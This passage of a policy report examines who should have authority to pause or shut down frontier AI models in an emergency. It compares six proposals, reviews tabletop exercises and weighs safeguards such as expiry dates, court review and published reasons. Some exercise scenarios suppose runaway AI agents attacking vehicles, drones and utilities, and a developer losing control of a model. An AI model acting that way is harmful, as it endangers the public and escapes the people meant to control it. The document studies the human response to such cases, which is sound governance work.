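| Ortega | An unnamed agency | The same agency, for containment | The same agency |
| CNAS | CAISI | Left to the playbooks | Left to the playbooks |
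| Chatham House | AI institutes | The government, under pre-defined conditions | Depends on the institutes' new role |
| Open Forum | Experts and companies | A lead minister, not named | Left to the plan |

All six proposals would have governments learn more from developers, and with good reason. CNAS (2026) recounts that after the Hugging Face attack, an OpenAI employee told TIME that related incidents had "been happening for a while" inside the company. Five of the six also recommend rehearsals. But none of the main recommendations specifies who would stand in for an official who cannot be reached, or who would lift a restriction, perhaps because naming one department would cause a dispute with the others.

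### What players did in rehearsals

In June 2024, more than 50 specialists from governments and companies took part in the US government's first simulation of an AI attack, a four-hour exercise at a Microsoft office. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) reports that CISA did not disclose the scenario, so outsiders could learn little from it.

Smith and colleagues at RAND ran their runaway-agent scenario four times in 2025. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises about an AI-generated virus. Its *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on three sessions with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France.

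| Exercise | Players | Scenario | What they favoured | What was unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway agents | 50, of whom 17 were current or former US officials | AI agents attack vehicles, drones and utilities | Shutting down the riskiest systems, then attacking the agents | How the government could get companies to shut down particular systems |
| AI-generated virus | 119 officials, analysts and specialists | An accidental release causes a pandemic | Better early warning of outbreaks | When to escalate; whether to restrict AI models or pursue the people misusing them |
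| European cyber crisis | 15 to 20 senior officials in each session | Criminals exploit a state-backed model, then a freely downloadable rival appears | Various steps, from restricting the model to testing vital systems with simulated attacks | When the attacks became a national crisis |

In the runaway-agent exercise, players advised an imaginary President, so nobody had to sign an order. The European officials played Cabinet members, which comes closer to testing who decides. Without an agreed threshold, they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They also had a conflict of interest, because in the scenario their own government had funded the model's developer, and acting against the company meant admitting a failure.

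The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes another exercise, in which players received ambiguous intelligence that a frontier developer might have lost control of a model. Signs of foreign interference appeared later, which would have made it harder to decide whether a technical agency or a security agency should lead.

These exercises are weak evidence of what a government would do. The organisers chose the players, and in one of the four runaway-agent sessions 11 of the 12 were analysts, most of them junior. A two-hour meeting with a facilitator leaves out tired officials, cautious lawyers and executives who do not answer the phone. The threat was real in all three of RAND's scenarios, so no group had to deal with the consequences of shutting down a model over a false alarm. Players also tend to ask for more preparation when they have just been through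 a simulated catastrophe.

A more useful exercise would begin with an unannounced call to the real duty officers at night. It would apply existing law and measure how long the officers took to find someone who could sign an order. Some of the calls should be false alarms.

### The case against broad emergency powers

In *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Frazier (2026) warns that fear of an AI catastrophe could make it normal for officials to invoke emergency powers before any emergency occurs.

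The threshold formula shows how this could happen. In the earlier example, a possible loss of $10 billion justified the shutdown at a probability of about 5%. An official who puts the loss at $10 trillion could justify the same shutdown at 0.005%, a probability too small for anyone to estimate reliably, and so would need almost no evidence. A law could guard against this by requiring specific evidence about the model, such as logs or test results, before any lasting shutdown, however large the feared loss.

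American presidents have stretched emergency powers before. In 2019 President Trump declared an emergency to pay for a border wall that Congress had refused to fund. Unlawful crossings were near a 40-year low, and Trump said "I didn't need to do this" (Goitein 2025, *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*). The law professors Joshua Braver and Ilya Somin argue that many emergency powers have become "near-blank checks" (abstract in Legal Theory Blog 2026, *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers*).

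Emergency powers over AI carry an added risk to free speech, because people use models to find information and to write. *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londono 2026), another Cato post, argues that the government's power to punish AI companies has few clear limits and endangers protected expression. For example, a government could call a chatbot's answers about a candidate a security threat and take it offline for the last three days of an election campaign. A short time limit on emergency orders would not prevent this, because the order would only need to last three days.

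The best reply is that the government would still have powers to use even if no new one were created. Healy (2024), also of Cato, told the Senate that most of the standby powers a president can use after declaring an emergency require little more than a signature. The June export controls did not even require a declaration, and no published standard governed them. *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026), a note by the law firm Spencer Fane, adds that the administration then missed its own deadline for a framework meant to prevent such crises.

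According to the Cato Institute's *Cato Handbook for Policymakers* (2022), nine out of ten countries have constitutions that specify in advance who can declare an emergency, under what conditions, and which powers follow. The handbook recommends that committees in both houses of Congress review the existing American emergency powers and propose repealing or revising the most dangerous ones.

The reply holds only if the new power replaces the old ones. Otherwise officials can choose whichever power has the fewest safeguards, and a careful AI law would only add an option. Of the bills before Congress, the FRONTIER Act comes closest to dealing with this, because one of its clauses makes the Commerce Secretary's power exclusive.

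### What each safeguard costs in speed

An *expiry date* doesn't limit the initial response, but it can end a measure too early. In Kentucky, a governor's disaster declaration lasts 30 days unless the legislature extends it. Schwab (2026) argues in *Gubernatorial Emergency Powers* that many states went too far when they restricted governors after Covid-19. He gives the example of a storm after which a part-time legislature might not return in time to extend the declaration, which would stall both the state's response and federal aid. An AI law could reduce this risk by requiring the legislature to vote before the deadline, even during a recess.

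*Legislative approval* before a shutdown would usually take far too long. Even with fast-track procedures, the CARES Act, Congress's 2020 pandemic relief law, took slightly over a week from the start of negotiations to the President's signature, according to *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*. Approval afterwards does not delay the first order. The proposed ARTICLE ONE Act would have ended national emergencies after 30 days unless Congress approved them. Schmidt's *The Dangerous Normalization of Emergency Powers* reports that committees in both chambers advanced it in December 2024 with only one vote against. It did not become law. Thirty days would be too long for AI, since the June controls on Fable 5 lasted only 18 days and would have ended before the deadline for approval.

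*Court review* before an order is issued could take hours, even with a judge on call. Review within two days of the order would not delay it, but would take engineers and lawyers away from the incident to prepare evidence. Judges also often defer to the government on national security, which weakens this safeguard.

An official can write a paragraph of *published reasons* in ten minutes, stating the evidence, the law that applies and what would end the order. A full explanation could follow within a week. Details that would help attackers could go privately to the court and a legislative committee.

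*A separate body to end the emergency* also causes no delay at the start, though it could restore a dangerous model too soon. Congress originally gave itself the right to end a national emergency by majority vote without the President's signature, but that provision proved unconstitutional, as Waldman, of the Brennan Center for Justice, explains. In 2019 Congress voted twice to end the border emergency, and Trump vetoed both resolutions. Congress later passed a resolution ending the Covid-19 emergency despite President Biden's opposition, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Constitution and Emergencies*. A president who wants to keep an emergency going can usually do so, which is a good reason for AI orders to end automatically unless another body renews them.

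All five safeguards apply only to formal orders. If Anthropic had complied when officials phoned in June, there would have been no order to publish, challenge or let expire. Officials should therefore have to record every request to withdraw a model and report it to the legislature within a week. Recording a request takes a few minutes and need not delay it.

### An illustration of how to divide the decisions

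The table below illustrates one possible design, which has not been tested. It assumes a country with its own frontier developers, an AI institute, a cyber agency and an independent board with fixed terms. The duty officer could act only under the narrow conditions for delegation described earlier.

| Decision | Who recommends | Who decides | Who substitutes | Who reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible pause: 4 hours by day, 12 overnight | The analyst on shift at the AI institute | The institute's duty officer | The cyber agency's duty officer | The minister, before the pause ends |
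| Lasting shutdown: up to 14 days | The institute, with advice from hospital and bank regulators on side effects | The lead minister and the independent board, both | A named second minister; the board's deputy chair | A court within two days; the legislature before any renewal |
| Public declaration: up to 30 days | The institute or the cyber agency | The lead minister | The same second minister | The legislature within seven days |
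| Stand-down | The institute, after checking the repair | The minister and the board, both, until the order expires | The same deputies | An outside investigator, who publishes a report |

The minister could extend a pause to a total of 48 hours so that the board had time to meet. In the hospital case, the duty officer would pause the model at 11:05 on Saturday night. The minister would have until 11:05 on Sunday morning to extend the pause, and the board would have until 11:05 on Monday night to agree to a longer shutdown. A declaration would alert agencies, release money and require developers to hand over records, but it would not switch anything off.

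Reasonable people would disagree with several of these choices. The most debatable is giving the power to order a pause to the institute that tests models, because developers may share less with a body that can shut them down. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* mentions one frontier developer that reportedly received legal advice not to help the government assess weapons risks, partly for fear of regulation. People who think voluntary testing is too valuable to risk might give the power to the cyber agency instead.

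People who distrust unelected boards could let the minister order a lasting shutdown alone, with a faster court hearing. The legislature's approval may be a formality where the governing party controls it, so critics of the government might prefer to have a court decide on renewals. Others would let only the head of government declare an emergency, because the announcement itself could start a run on banks.

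A country with no frontier developers would need a different table. Like Britain, it would usually depend on another government to stop the model itself, so the most important entry might be the official who contacts the US or Chinese government.
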